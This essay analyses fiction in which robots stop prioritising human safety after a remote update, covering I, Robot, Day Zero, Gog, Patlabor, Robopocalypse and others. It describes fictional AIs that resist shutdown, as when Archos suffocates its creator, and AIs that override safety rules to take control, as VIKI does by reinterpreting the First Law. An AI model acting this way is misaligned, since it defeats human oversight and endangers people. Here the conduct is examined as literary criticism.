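# Stories of robots that stop putting human safety first after a remote update, and the fears they express

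## The plot and its parts

In a recurring science fiction plot, a robot that works for people under a rule against hurting them receives new instructions remotely and stops putting human safety first. The clearest cases are Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) and C. Robert Cargill's novel *Day Zero* (2021), though writers have told related stories about artificial servants since the 1920s. Readers disagree about what the plot expresses, partly because quite different things can happen to the robot in stories that seem similar. It therefore helps to define the plot narrowly and separate its parts before interpreting it.

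A story has this plot if it meets four conditions:

1. A robot serves people or guards them.
2. The robot has a safety constraint, meaning a built-in rule that forbids it to harm people or to let them come to harm.
3. After delivery, a change reaches the robot from outside. In the clear cases this is a remote update: somebody, or some other machine, sends new software or new instructions over a distance.
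4. Human safety then ranks lower among the robot's goals than it did before.

The fourth condition is meant to cover any method. To "reprioritise" a robot here means to give human safety a lower priority, whether the change removes the protective rule, weakens it, reinterprets it or overrules it.

Two similar kinds of story fall outside the definition. The killer machine of *The Terminator* (1984) never had a safety constraint for an update to remove, because its maker wanted it to kill. In *Westworld* (1973), the androids of an amusement park start out harmless but turn on the guests because they malfunction, not because anyone updates them. In a malfunction story, the audience wonders why the machine failed. In an update story, the machine works properly and follows its current instructions, but the people living with it did not choose those instructions.

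The second condition matters because people would not let the robot into their homes without the constraint. According to the studio's *I, Robot Retail Pressbook* (2004), people in the film believe their robots are "3 Laws Safe". Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, likewise writes that the robots do chores for their owners and that people consider them safe because their programming makes them obey three laws.

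### The Three Laws as a ranking

Those laws come from the American writer Isaac Asimov, who first set them out together in his story "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase, the Three Laws of Robotics are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or the Second Law.

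The two "unless" clauses rank the laws strictly. A lower law counts only when the higher ones leave the choice open, so avoiding disobedience or damage to the robot, however great, can never justify an injury to a person. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Each action open to the robot gets three numbers, (h, d, s), where h is the harm to people that the robot would do or allow, d is the disobedience to human orders, and s is the damage to itself. The robot chooses the action with the lowest h, breaks ties by the lowest d, and breaks any remaining ties by the lowest s.

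Asimov gave no such formula, and it is tidier than his laws. It treats harm as a quantity, and it adds together the harm a robot does and the harm it fails to prevent, although the First Law has nothing to say about trading one against the other. It does show what "ranking" means, though, and people who know the film well can miss this. In one scene Del Spooner, the detective at the centre of the story, starts shooting robots that stand in formation in a warehouse, and they do not run. Mind Matters' *I, Robot Merges Sci-Fi and Noir Beautifully* (2024) calls this a plot hole, on the ground that a robot under orders to stand and be shot faces a contradiction between the Second Law and the Third. The two would contradict each other if they had equal rank. Since the Third yields to the Second, a robot with an order to stay put stays put and takes the bullet. (A robot with no such order ought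 to dodge, so the reviewer may have half a point about the scene.)

### Four ways to change the ranking

An update can make human safety a lower priority in at least four ways. It can delete a rule, shorten one, widen the group that a rule protects, or override the rules with an outside command.

For example, a person walks out of their front door at night during a curfew and tells the robot at the gate to stand aside. The robot can let them pass into the quiet street or restrain them, which will bruise their arm.

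Under the original ranking, the robot lets the person pass. Restraining them does some harm and standing aside does none, so the First Law requires the robot to stand aside. If the robot could restrain them without injury, neither option would do harm, setting aside whether confinement is itself a harm. The Second Law would then apply, and the robot would still stand aside because the person told it to. The outcome changes only if the street is dangerous. If there is shooting round the corner, letting the person go means allowing them to come to harm, so the robot must hold them back whatever they say. Even an unaltered robot will therefore sometimes use force on people for their own good.

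**Deleting a rule.** Deleting the First Law shrinks the ranking to (d, s), so the robot does what people tell it. If the walker is the only one giving orders, it stands aside, as before. If somebody else orders it to hold the walker, no remaining law stops it from breaking the walker's arm. If two people give opposite orders, the remaining laws do not settle whose order counts. Deleting all three laws leaves the robot with no ranking, so it does whatever it wants, if it wants anything. *Day Zero* is closer to this case, since an update lifts the robots' restraints and leaves each of them to decide what to do.

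**Shortening a rule.** The First Law forbids robots to injure people and requires them to prevent harm, and an engineer can keep one half without the other. Asimov tried this in "Little Lost Robot", where people work near radiation that is harmless to them in short spells but ruins a robot's brain. The robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues, so the manufacturer supplies some that have only the ban on injuring people. These robots have the shorter rule from the start, so the story is not itself an update plot. On the quiet street, a robot with the shortened rule lets the walker pass, as any other robot would. If there is shooting, however, it is free to let the walker go towards it. In Asimov's story, such a robot could even drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then not catch it. A robot that must prevent harm but may inflict it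 will seize the walker whenever it foresees trouble.

**Widening whom the rule protects.** The robot's first concern becomes humanity as a whole, an idea Asimov later placed above his three laws as the Zeroth Law. The ranking becomes (H, h, d, s), with H for harm to humanity. One person's evening walk makes no difference to H. But suppose the robot believes that the curfew prevents a catastrophe and works only if robots enforce it on everyone. Then a practice of letting walkers through raises H, so the robot holds the walker. The strict ranking that used to protect the walker now works against them, because any reduction in H, however small or doubtful, outweighs any injury to one person.

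When the rules are overridden from outside, the robot keeps all three laws, but a new entry goes in front of them, giving (c, h, d, s), where c is disobedience to an outside controller. The controller commands the robot to hold the walker, and the robot obeys, although its own laws would have let them go. Once the command stops, c is zero for both actions, so h again determines the robot's choice, and the robot opens its hand.

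An onlooker would see the same behaviour from a robot without the First Law that is following someone's order, a robot with a widened rule and a robot under outside command. The writer has to show the difference through dialogue or later events, and *I, Robot* does so only partly.

### The story of *I, Robot* (2004)

The film's producers combined an existing mystery script, "Hardwired", with Asimov's material, according to the *I, Robot Retail Pressbook*. The story is set in Chicago in 2035, where robots do much of the menial work. *The Post-White Imaginary in Alex Proyas's I, Robot* (Brayton, 2008) lists custodians, mail carriers and maidservants among them. Nearly everyone trusts the robots except Spooner, played by Will Smith. Early in the film, he tackles a robot that he thinks has stolen a purse, but it is helping a woman with asthma.

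Spooner's distrust of robots goes back to a car accident. A passing robot, an older model called the NS-4, could save either him or a girl called Sarah from drowning. It put his chance of survival at 45 per cent and hers at 11 per cent, and it saved him. The First Law required it to save both but did not cover a case where it could save only one, so it went by the odds. No update had changed this robot, which shows that the film's machines already treat harm to people as something to calculate.

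The main story begins when Alfred Lanning, co-founder of the manufacturer U.S. Robotics (USR), falls to his death from his laboratory window on the eve of the largest distribution of domestic robots in American history. The new model, the NS-5, unlike its predecessors, has a permanent network link to the company's central computer, VIKI (for Virtual Interactive Kinetic Intelligence). According to the film's question-and-answer page on IMDb, the online film database, VIKI ordinarily uses the link to keep the robots up to date with new information so that they can serve people better. The robots become dangerous through this service feature, which customers have accepted, and not through a break-in.

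Spooner suspects Sonny, an unusual NS-5 that he finds hiding in Lanning's laboratory. Lanning built Sonny out of a denser alloy, gave him no link to USR and left him able to choose whether to follow the Three Laws. As Spooner investigates, two truckloads of ordinary NS-5s attack his car. In a line quoted on IMDb's *I, Robot (2004)* page, they tell him that he is "experiencing a car accident". Later he finds NS-5s destroying the older models in storage. They have reason to, because the older robots have no link to VIKI and still have the First Law as Asimov wrote it, which would oblige them to protect people from the new ones.

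Then the NS-5s fill the streets of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago and confine people to their homes. A review from the Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion research group, describes robots that announce a curfew, throttle people who resist and tell them they have been "deemed hazardous".

Spooner first blames Lawrence Robertson, the head of USR, but finds him strangled in his office and realises that VIKI is directing the robots. She argues, roughly, that the First Law forbids her to let human beings come to harm through inaction, and that their wars and pollution will lead to their extinction if nobody stops them. Standing by would therefore break the law, so she must take control, even if some people get hurt and all of them lose some freedom. Her argument moves from "a human being" to "humanity" without acknowledging the change. Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, a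 philosopher's essay on the film, identifies the same shift. The law reads like an absolute ban on harming any individual, but VIKI takes it to cover humanity as a whole. Once she reads it that way, telling her to stop is useless, because the Second Law gives way to the First. She believes she is still obeying the laws, and tells Spooner, "The three laws are all that guide me."

Grau adds that the film gives the audience no reason to doubt VIKI's forecast and never shows the robots killing anyone while they take control. One robot even says they are trying to avoid human losses. This is mostly fair, but it leaves out Robertson's death and the attempt on Spooner's life. VIKI restrains most people but is willing to kill the few who get in her way.

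Lanning had foreseen this. VIKI watched him too closely for him to warn anyone, so he ordered Sonny to kill him and left clues to lead Spooner to VIKI. A robot bound by the First Law would have refused that order. Spooner, Sonny and Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, fight their way to VIKI's core, and Spooner injects it with nanites, microscopic machines that destroy her. The NS-5s stop at once and return to their original behavior. USR recalls them and stores them on the dry bed of Lake Michigan. In the last shot, Sonny stands on a hill above them as they turn to look at him.

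### Does VIKI rewrite the robots or steer them?

Accounts of the film differ on what VIKI does to the NS-5s. Brayton writes that she "reprograms" them to imprison the residents of the three cities. If so, each robot acts on its own altered priorities. According to IMDb, the robots simply follow VIKI's commands while the link is open, as shown by a red light on each robot. The same page says that the robots technically break no law and that only VIKI does.

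That conclusion is less certain than the account it is based on. The Second Law covers orders from human beings, and VIKI is not human. Even a human order could not permit a robot to strangle somebody. A robot that follows VIKI must therefore either have a new top priority or have stopped applying its own priorities and be under her direct control.

The ending favours the view that VIKI steers the robots rather than rewriting their priorities, because they return to normal as soon as the link goes dead. If she had written new priorities into each machine, those priorities should have outlasted her, and Spooner would still have faced a city full of altered robots after destroying her. The rewriting account could still work if the link renews the change from moment to moment, or if each robot keeps a copy of its original programming and falls back on it when the signal stops, but both explanations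 add something to the story.

Vintar (2002), a draft screenplay of *I, Robot* from two years before the release, does not settle the matter. It is recognisably an early version of the film, but the dead scientist is Heinrich Hogenmiller and the building's computer is Hector, who appears as a smiling yellow face. Calvin does state the rule in strong terms: a robot cannot murder a human being, "not if it was ordered to kill" and not to protect its own existence. The draft is therefore good evidence about the rule that an update would have to defeat, but not about how VIKI defeats it in the finished film. Steering is the better reading of that film, though not a certain one.

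A story fits the plot whether somebody steers the robot over a remote link or rewrites its programming, because human safety drops in rank either way. The difference matters a good deal for the remedy, since cutting the link fixes the robot only if somebody is steering it.

### Updates that free and updates that command

For interpreting these stories, it matters more whether the update lifts a constraint and leaves the robot to decide what to do, as in *Day Zero*, or makes the robot carry out someone else's will, as in *I, Robot*. A rough test is to imagine that the sender disappears the day after the update. Freed robots would carry on with whatever they had chosen, whereas robots under live command would stop, as the NS-5s do. The test can fail because a sender can also program a standing order into a robot, and that order would outlast the sender without making the robot any freer.

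A robot that loses the First Law but keeps the Second has to obey even orders to harm people, because the First Law was its only ground for refusing an order. An update frees the robot only if it also removes the duty to obey. "The robots lost their safety rule" can therefore describe either a slave revolt or an army, so a reader needs to know whether the robots still have to obey.

*I, Robot* also depicts a good deal of machine autonomy, but the update isn't its source. Autonomy here can mean choosing one's actions or choosing one's goals. An ordinary NS-5 chooses its actions, such as how to make a pie, but its makers set its goals. Sonny can set aside the Laws themselves because Lanning built him that way. VIKI is harder to place. She claims to have kept her goal and improved only her understanding of it, yet her new reading permits nearly everything the old one ruled out. She reasons her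 way to this new priority without being sent a new instruction, then imposes it on thousands of other machines through the network. Sonny, the robot with real freedom, helps to stop them.

This mixture lets people find quite different fears in the same story. There are five main views:

- People fear a machine that chooses for itself, and the update is merely the moment at which it starts to choose.
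- People fear whoever controls the update, because a company, a government, an intruder or a central machine could turn a robot in the home against the people who live there.
- People fear a safety rule applied too far, so that the robot goes on protecting them and the protection is what does the harm.
- The stories are about servants and masters, and they express unease about keeping a being that must work and obey, together with the suspicion that it would have reason to rebel.
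- The plot is a storytelling device, which writers use because it turns a trusted machine into a threat quickly and everywhere at once, and no particular fear need lie behind it.

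## First view: people fear a machine that chooses for itself

On this view, people fear that the update frees the robot to treat them however it wants, and who sent the update hardly matters. Before the update, they can rely on the robot to put their safety first, whatever it wants.

Isaac Asimov wanted to argue against this fear, so he gave it a name, the Frankenstein complex. It is the expectation that an artificial being will turn on its maker. He defined it as "the unreasoning human fear of robots", according to an Aberystwyth University account of attitudes to technology.

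### Where Asimov thought the fear came from

The people in Asimov's early stories suffer from the Frankenstein complex, and they treat robots badly because of it. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", collected in *The Rest of the Robots* (Asimov, 1964), a robot built to operate a machine on the moon gets lost on Earth. Nearly everyone who meets it shouts and runs, and one man shoots at it, while the robot worries about falling behind on its work quota.

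Asimov thought the fear began as a fear of dangerous knowledge. He saw Victor Frankenstein, in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, as another Faust, the scholar of legend who seeks knowledge not meant for humans. Science might one day animate dead matter, but only God could supply a soul, so Frankenstein could at best make an intelligence without one. Asimov believed that industrial progress pushed this fear aside during the nineteenth century and that the First World War brought it back, because science had supplied new explosives, bombers and poison gas. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", appeared soon after the war, and its robots destroy what is left of humanity. By the 1930s Asimov was tired of reading magazines in which, as he remembered it, robots did little except destroy their creators.

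In 1981 Asimov added an explanation that fits the update plot better. He wrote that human tools have moved steadily away from direct control, and that "as the human control decreases, the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion", in a passage that Aberystwyth University also reproduces. People can feel this fear in advance because they can easily imagine the trend continuing until nobody controls the machine at all. Asimov thought a deeper fear lay behind it, the fear of irreversible change, and especially of being replaced, as the young replace the old.

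Asimov argued that a robot is an artefact like any other, and that people build safety into artefacts. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have valves. The Three Laws were meant to be the robot's equivalent. But the comparison fails in the update plot, because nobody can remove a knife's hilt remotely.

The laws also draw attention to the danger they are meant to remove. Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, point out that a maker who must install such laws for his own protection is treating robots as dangerous in general. They do not think robots are inherently a menace, and they trace the fear to religious bans on imitating God and to the experience of the industrial revolution. But their point about the laws supports the first view, because a customer who is told that three laws make a robot safe can infer that it might be dangerous without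 them.

Barthelmess and Furbach think that the legend of the Golem fits the robot plot better than *Frankenstein* does. In the most common version, Rabbi Löw of Prague makes a man out of clay to protect the Jewish ghetto and has to deactivate him every Sabbath. One week the rabbi forgets, and in most tellings the guardian becomes a monster. Like the update plot, the legend has a protector, a safety routine and a lapse. But as the Aberystwyth account notes, the Golem has no conscious will of its own, whereas people see the machines of later stories as making decisions as well as applying rules. A lorry without brakes is also out of control, but it has not chosen anything, so the first view fits a story only if the audience sees the robot's actions as decisions.

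### Dominance and uprising

The best scholarly support for this view is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
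| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

In each pair, the hope depends on controlling the machines, and the fear is of losing that control. Someone who doesn't need to work because machines do as they are told has a life of ease, but if that person loses control of the machines, the same idleness looks like redundancy. The connection is closest between dominance and uprising, because the hope and the fear both grow with the machine's power. A robot army gives its owner power over others for as long as it obeys, so making it stronger increases what the owner stands to gain as well as what the owner stands to lose if it stops obeying.

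The update plot brings this pairing of usefulness and danger into the home. A family that wants a robot to protect a child needs one that is strong, quick and always on watch, and each of those qualities would also make it a better killer. A weaker robot would be safer but less useful. The update takes away the family's control over the power they chose to buy, without adding any weapon or strength.

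Cave and Dihal's paired categories show that a fear of uprising is part of how people imagine intelligent machines, but they do not measure how often or how strongly people feel it. "Uprising", as the table uses the word, could also cover both machines that decide to turn against people and machines that somebody orders to do so. Support for the first view in particular therefore has to come from a story in which the robots plainly decide for themselves.

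### *Day Zero*: the same update, different robots

Cargill's novel tells that story. It is set in a society where robots that think and feel work in people's homes, after automation has wiped out half a billion jobs in under a decade. The narrator, Pounce, is a "nannybot" in the shape of a plush tiger who looks after eight-year-old Ezra Reinhart. At the start, he finds the box he came in, stored in the attic, and he will go back into it when Ezra outgrows him. Pounce fears obsolescence, which Cave and Dihal's scheme treats as a human fear.

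Elsewhere, a robot called Isaac has won his freedom and founded a town for other free robots in the former Rust Belt. According to Publishers Weekly, terrorists set off a bomb there during his speech announcing the town's incorporation, destroying him and his followers. Amazing Stories describes a nuclear explosion, while *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Day Zero by C. Robert Cargill* describes an electromagnetic pulse. Both may be right, since a nuclear weapon produces such a pulse. A small group of labour robots, having already disabled the controls that should stop them, then kills the people responsible. According to Amazing Stories, they touch nobody else and walk calmly away.

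The government responds by ordering the shutdown of every robot. Then a software update reaches robots everywhere, from a source that Kirkus Reviews (2021) calls mysterious. Once it arrives, a robot may put its own survival first, and many start killing people. The robots turn murderous only after people have condemned all of them for what a few did.

*Read an Excerpt From C. Robert Cargill's Day Zero* (Cargill, 2021) describes the minutes after the domestic robot Ariadne kills Ezra's parents, Sylvia and Bradley, in the Reinhart house. The parents had once told Pounce to take the boy and run to the panic room if anything happened to them. Pounce lifts Ezra out of bed, carries him there and locks the door with a code, the boy's birthday. In the dark he realises that Sylvia and Bradley are dead and that he did nothing to prevent it, and he says he had only been reacting, not thinking.

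During the rescue, he is still carrying out an instruction from two people who have just died. The free choice for which reviewers praise him comes afterwards, when he could join the revolt but instead sets out to take Ezra through a country full of robots that want the boy dead.

### A kill switch or a ban on harm?

The first view depends on what the update removes, and reviewers disagree about that. Kirkus Reviews says the update disables the universal programming that prevents robots from harming people. BookBrowse says it removes the "Robot Kill Switch", a fail-safe that would have let humans turn the robots off. Amazing Stories also describes a kill switch, but one that shuts a robot down if it tries to break any of the Three Laws.

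The events of the novel best fit an automatic switch. If the switch were only an off button for humans to press, nothing inside Ariadne would have prevented her from killing the Reinharts a day earlier, and the update would only have made it harder for anyone to stop her. Yet before the update the robots cannot harm a person or refuse an order, according to the New York Journal of Books review *Day Zero*. A kill switch that trips whenever a robot breaks a law explains this, because it effectively bans harm, and deleting it lifts the ban. Kirkus Reviews describes the ban and Amazing Stories describes the kill switch. Only the BookBrowse version, in which a human has to use the switch, needs correcting.

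The book's wording also suggests that the update lets robots choose for themselves. As Pounce runs for the panic room, he considers what will happen "if Ariadne decided to kill Ezra as well". He assumes the decision is hers, which would be odd if he thought she was under someone else's orders.

This safety constraint differs from Asimov's in a way that helps the first view. An Asimov robot does not want to do what the First Law forbids. Cargill's robots have preferences of their own, and the switch merely shortens the list of things they can do:

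- Before the update, each robot takes the option it likes best among those that will not trip the switch.
- After the update, each robot takes the option it likes best, without that limit.

The update changes every robot in the same way, without altering its preferences. A robot whose favourite option was already permitted carries on as before, while one that wanted something forbidden now does it. The two could have behaved identically for years while the switch was in place, so the family had no way to tell Ariadne from Pounce.

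Robots that receive the same update can act differently, which supports this view. In *Day Zero*, one robot in the house murders the adults, while another risks everything for the child. If the update had carried an order, both should have obeyed it, as the NS-5s do when VIKI directs them. Since the update was the same for both, the difference must come from the robots themselves. On this reading, people fear finding out what a trusted machine wanted all along.

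However, Pounce himself wonders whether he loves Ezra simply because he was wired to. His maker designed him to protect a child and gave him a combat mode called "Mama Bear", which he uses throughout the journey. Perhaps he and Ariadne differ only in how they were designed. The Amazing Stories review offers slight evidence against this, describing the robots who defended the children in their care as "few and far between". If factory settings decided the matter, we would expect nearly every nannybot to have defended them. But this argument rests on one reviewer's phrase, and the novel seems to leave the question open deliberately.

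The first view can hold under either answer, but it is weaker if Pounce's love came from the factory. He would then choose his actions but not his goals, and people would fear a machine acting on goals that its owners never properly understood.

Pounce, the most lovable character in *Day Zero*, is also a robot that chooses for itself, which is harder to explain on this view. If readers simply feared machine autonomy, he ought to disturb them, but reviewers found him touching, and BookBrowse's was sorry to say goodbye to him. Robots' freedom to choose leads to the parents' deaths, but it also lets Pounce save their son. *Day Zero* therefore supports a narrower claim, that people fear a machine's choice when they cannot predict it.

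### When one machine takes over the others

In two other stories, something other than the robot makes the choice. *The Invisible Boy* (1957) brings back Robby the Robot from *Forbidden Planet* (1956). In that film, Robby's maker demonstrates his safety constraint by ordering him to shoot a visitor, and Robby seizes up in a shower of sparks. In *The Invisible Boy*, ten-year-old Timmie gets Robby working again with help from a supercomputer that his father runs. The computer has been manipulating its operators for years and wants to rule the world from a satellite. It takes control of Robby, overrides his inhibition against harm, and holds Timmie hostage to make his father give up the code that would set it free. By the end, the computer has lost and Robby is back with the family.

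Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) works on a much larger scale. A professor creates an artificial intelligence called Archos to see how far such a mind can develop. Archos announces that it will take over the pursuit of knowledge from humanity, and when the professor tries to destroy it, it removes the oxygen from his sealed laboratory. It then spreads a "precursor virus" to measure how people respond to aggression from robots. A domestic robot attacks the staff of a frozen yogurt shop and kills one. A talking doll attacks the ten-year-old daughter of a congresswoman who has proposed a law on robot defence. In Tokyo, an android called Mikiko nearly strangles Takeo Nomura, the elderly repairman who loves her. Some months later, at Zero Hour, cars hunt pedestrians and lifts drop their passengers.

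A formal safety rule matters less in Wilson's *Robopocalypse* than in Asimov's or Cargill's work, so the novel fits the definition of the plot more loosely. Its machines are ordinary products that people trust near their children, until a change from outside makes the machines dangerous.

In each story, a single machine gains autonomy, forms a goal of its own and attacks the people who built it. The first view fits that machine, but not the robots it uses to attack, which have chosen nothing. Robby has little freedom to begin with and less once the computer controls him, and Mikiko does not want to strangle Nomura. At least one robot in each story loses autonomy, and in *Robopocalypse* very many do. Someone who fears autonomous robots should then find the robot in the kitchen less frightening after the takeover than before, which is absurd.

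*Robopocalypse* strengthens the objection further, because a signal that frees robots helps to save humanity after an update that put robots under Archos's command nearly ended it. Nomura repairs Mikiko and frees her mind from Archos, and Mikiko then transmits a signal that frees other humanoid robots. Some of these "freeborn" machines, now able to do as they like, decide to help the humans. One of them, Nine Oh Two, disables the antenna through which Archos runs its armies and then destroys Archos.

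A defender of the first view can reply that people fear the system as a whole. A person being strangled by a robot is being attacked by Archos, and the robot is the part of Archos in the room. Di Filippo aptly writes that CISSUS, the supercomputer in *Day Zero*, uses individual robots "as its limbs". People can fear an attacker without believing that his arm has a will of its own. A set of machines that used to serve people now pursues a purpose that no person gave it, and it matters little to the victim whether the decisions happen in the robot's head or in a bunker in Alaska.

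The reply works for these two stories, mainly because Archos and the supercomputer choose their own goals. It also explains why audiences can welcome Robby and the freeborn robots at the end without inconsistency. Those robots also choose how to act, but they choose to side with people, while the central machine in each story has chosen a goal that leaves people out.

The reply weakens the view somewhat. If people fear the whole system, the household robot's own choices no longer explain the fear, and the explanation depends on what is at the system's centre. Suppose a general, instead of Archos, sent the same commands from the bunker to the same cars and dolls. Zero Hour would look the same from the street and kill as many people, but no machine would have chosen anything. Asimov might have found that version more believable, since, according to the University of Michigan's summary of his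 outlook, the only danger from robots would be their masters.

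## Second view: people fear whoever controls the update

On this view, the robot is dangerous because it is as strong and obedient as it was before the update, but somebody other than the family now gives the orders.

If the danger is the robot's own choices, as in the first view, people would be safer if it had less freedom. The second view, that the danger is its obedience, implies that it should have more, because a robot that can refuse orders can also refuse an intruder's. Martha Wells's novella *All Systems Red* (2017) can help to decide between the views because it contains both a free robot and obedient ones. Most of the other stories contain only obedient machines and differ mainly in who takes control and how.

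### From a radio beam to a software service

*Gog* (1954) is set in an underground laboratory in the American desert, where scientists are preparing to build a space station. A computer called NOVAC runs every experiment and directs two robots, Gog and Magog. According to Scifist's *Gog* (2021), a review of the film, neither the computer nor the robots are sentient, and they take their commands from punched paper strips. Then the equipment begins to kill people. Two scientists freeze to death in a cold chamber, a centrifuge jams at top speed with two people on it, and Gog crushes one of the computer's operators and strangles its designer. The investigator has to work out whether NOVAC is thinking for itself or somebody is controlling it, the same question that divides the first view from the second.

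In *Gog*, enemy agents control the machines. According to the synopsis on the website of TCM, the American film channel, they hid a receiver and a transmitter in the computer NOVAC while it was being built. An aircraft circling over the laboratory sends high-frequency signals to the receiver, and NOVAC passes the commands on to the robots Gog and Magog. Without the receiver, a saboteur would have had to feed a tape into NOVAC in the computer room. Magog removes the safety rod from the nuclear reactor before the investigators destroy the robot with a flame-thrower. Gog stops when fighter planes shoot down the aircraft, much as the NS-5s in *I, Robot* stop when they lose their link to VIKI.

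The Berlin film festival's programme note describes Gog and Magog as harmless robots that an unknown force turns into aggressive instruments. That is right about the plot, but no built-in rule keeps the robots harmless. They have hurt nobody because nobody has fed them a tape that tells them to. *Gog* is therefore a forerunner of the update plot rather than a full case of it, and it shows obedience without any safety constraint.

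Critics differ on whether the film is also afraid of the machines. For Midnight Only, a film review site, the real villain is the Cold War enemy, whom the script never names. Dennis Schwartz Reviews finds American paranoia about foreigners and about machines. The ending favours the first reading. With the aircraft destroyed, the laboratory's director tells a government official that the project is on schedule and that a model station will go up the next day. People who had come to fear automation would hardly carry on like this, but it makes sense if the danger was the enemy and the enemy's plane is gone. (The enemy's plan is another matter. Manapop's *Gog (1954) Review* points out that the investigators have already found hidden beacons that could guide a nuclear missile to the site, so the robots seem a roundabout way to destroy it.)

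Scifist credits the film with foreseeing remote hacking decades before the internet. The film had good reason to put the transmitter overhead, because ultra-high-frequency signals travel mostly in straight lines, although Scifist complains that radio waves do not need a line of sight. Getting the signals through the rock would have been harder. Radio control was familiar by 1954, since armed forces had used it to fly pilotless aircraft during the Second World War. The newer idea was to put a computer between the radio and the machines, so that a single hidden receiver gave the enemy control of the cold chamber, the centrifuge and both robots. Scifist mentions a precedent for this in the 1934 German film *Der Herr der Welt* ("Master of the World"), in which a mad scientist runs an army of robots from what is in effect a central computer.

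Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Patlabor: The Movie* (1989) is set in Tokyo in 1999, where builders use large robots called Labors, which normally have a human pilot. Several Labors start up and go out of control, some with nobody aboard. A police unit traces the trouble to the Hyper Operating System, a new operating system from the manufacturer Shinohara Heavy Industries. Its main programmer, Eiichi Hoba, had hidden malicious code in it and had killed himself a few days earlier.

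Hoba's code is a logic bomb, which lies dormant until a particular condition occurs, in this case a low-frequency sound that high-rise buildings make in the wind. When a Labor's sensors pick up the sound, the Labor goes out of control. A simulation shows that a gale blowing on the Ark, an enormous steel structure in Tokyo Bay where the company makes Labors, could set off every Labor in the city. Forecasters expect a typhoon within two days. Hoba is dead and there is no transmitter to disable, so the police destroy the Ark.

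Unlike the enemy in *Gog*, Hoba needed no aircraft or hidden hardware, because customers installed his malicious code themselves as part of an official upgrade. The weather triggers the code, so nobody has to send a command on the day. His robots are no freer than Gog, because they still follow his order after he is gone.

This was a realistic worry in 1989. The Brain virus had been spreading between personal computers on floppy disks since 1986, and in November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted thousands of machines on the early internet. But most people still got new software by choosing to install it, as the owners in *Patlabor* do.

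By the time *I, Robot* came out, software companies were routinely sending changes to customers' computers. Microsoft had built automatic updates into Windows in 2000, and in August 2004, weeks after the film opened, it released a large update to Windows XP that prompted people to turn on automatic updates. VIKI updates the NS-5 household robots in the same way, through a permanent link. Owners in *Patlabor* decide whether to install HOS, but owners in *I, Robot* accept the link once, when the robot arrives, and have no say in later changes.

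Taking control gets easier from each of these films to the next. The enemy in *Gog* needs both agents where NOVAC is built and a plane overhead to command one laboratory. Hoba can reach Labors across Tokyo through his job alone. VIKI uses a channel that people in three cities have already let into their homes. Three films are too few to establish a trend, and some later ones go the other way. In *Alien: Romulus* (2024), somebody changes the robot by pushing a chip into it by hand, although phones and cars were already updating over the air by then. Writers seem to borrow from the technology around them only when it suits the story.

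### Companies, owners and criminals

In later stories, the change often comes from someone much closer to the robot than a foreign enemy, such as the company that made it or the person who lives with it.

In Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop* (1987), a company called Omni Consumer Products turns a murdered Detroit policeman, Alex Murphy, into a cyborg. Three of his directives are public: serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. A fourth, which is classified, forbids him to act against a senior officer of the company. Murphy learns this when he tries to arrest Dick Jones, a senior executive who has arranged a murder, and his body shuts down. At the end the head of the company sacks Jones, so the directive no longer covers him, and Murphy shoots him.

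In *RoboCop*, a hidden directive ranks the company's executives above the innocent people Murphy is supposed to protect. The company installed it before he went on patrol, although he discovers it only later, so it is not an update and the film falls outside the plot as defined here. But the film expresses the second view very directly, because the public believes it has a police officer while the company has made sure he cannot act against its executives.

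The 2014 remake of *RoboCop* goes further. Popular Science's *You Have Already Complied* explains that American law in the film bars robots from pulling the trigger, on the grounds that only a conscious being can understand what it means to take a life. The company, now called OmniCorp, gets around the law by putting a human brain in the machine. When Murphy responds to a crime, preset algorithms determine what he does, and implants send signals to his brain that make him believe the decision was his own. The director, José Padilha, says the system "creates the illusion of free will."

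If Murphy can be wrong about whether he chose, an onlooker can be wrong too. Some robots that seem to choose to hurt people, and so seem to support the first view, might be following instructions the story doesn't show. But this argument needs evidence from the particular story, because otherwise a defender of the second view could claim that every free robot in fiction is really under someone else's control.

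*Alien: Romulus* is closer to the update plot. The android Andy grew up as the companion of Rain, a young colonist whose father salvaged him. According to Inverse, his only directive is to do what is best for her. On an abandoned space station, Rain takes a module from another android, Rook, and puts it into Andy to get into restricted systems. The module makes him stronger, faster and cleverer, but according to the film-analysis site Film Colossus, it also replaces his directive with one to do what is best for the company.

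The module changes Andy's directive only by replacing Rain with the company, so he must now do what is best for the company. He needs no new wish to hurt anyone to become a danger to Rain, because he serves the company as faithfully as he served her and puts its interests first when the two conflict. In this case, a rule about protecting someone protects them only if they also control who the rule is about.

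SlashFilm's *Alien*, an essay on the whole series, treats the module as a parasite that makes Andy colder and more ruthless until it is removed. The essay compares him with Ash, the android in the original *Alien* (1979), who carries out a secret Special Order from the company. This reading fits the second view well. But Inverse notes that the upgrade also makes Andy acutely aware of the gap between himself and other people, so some of his coldness may be his own reaction to how they have treated him.

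Rain changes Andy herself, with nobody from the company present. She wants the access that comes with the change, but it also brings the company's directive. Customers in *Patlabor* make a similar bargain when they install HOS.

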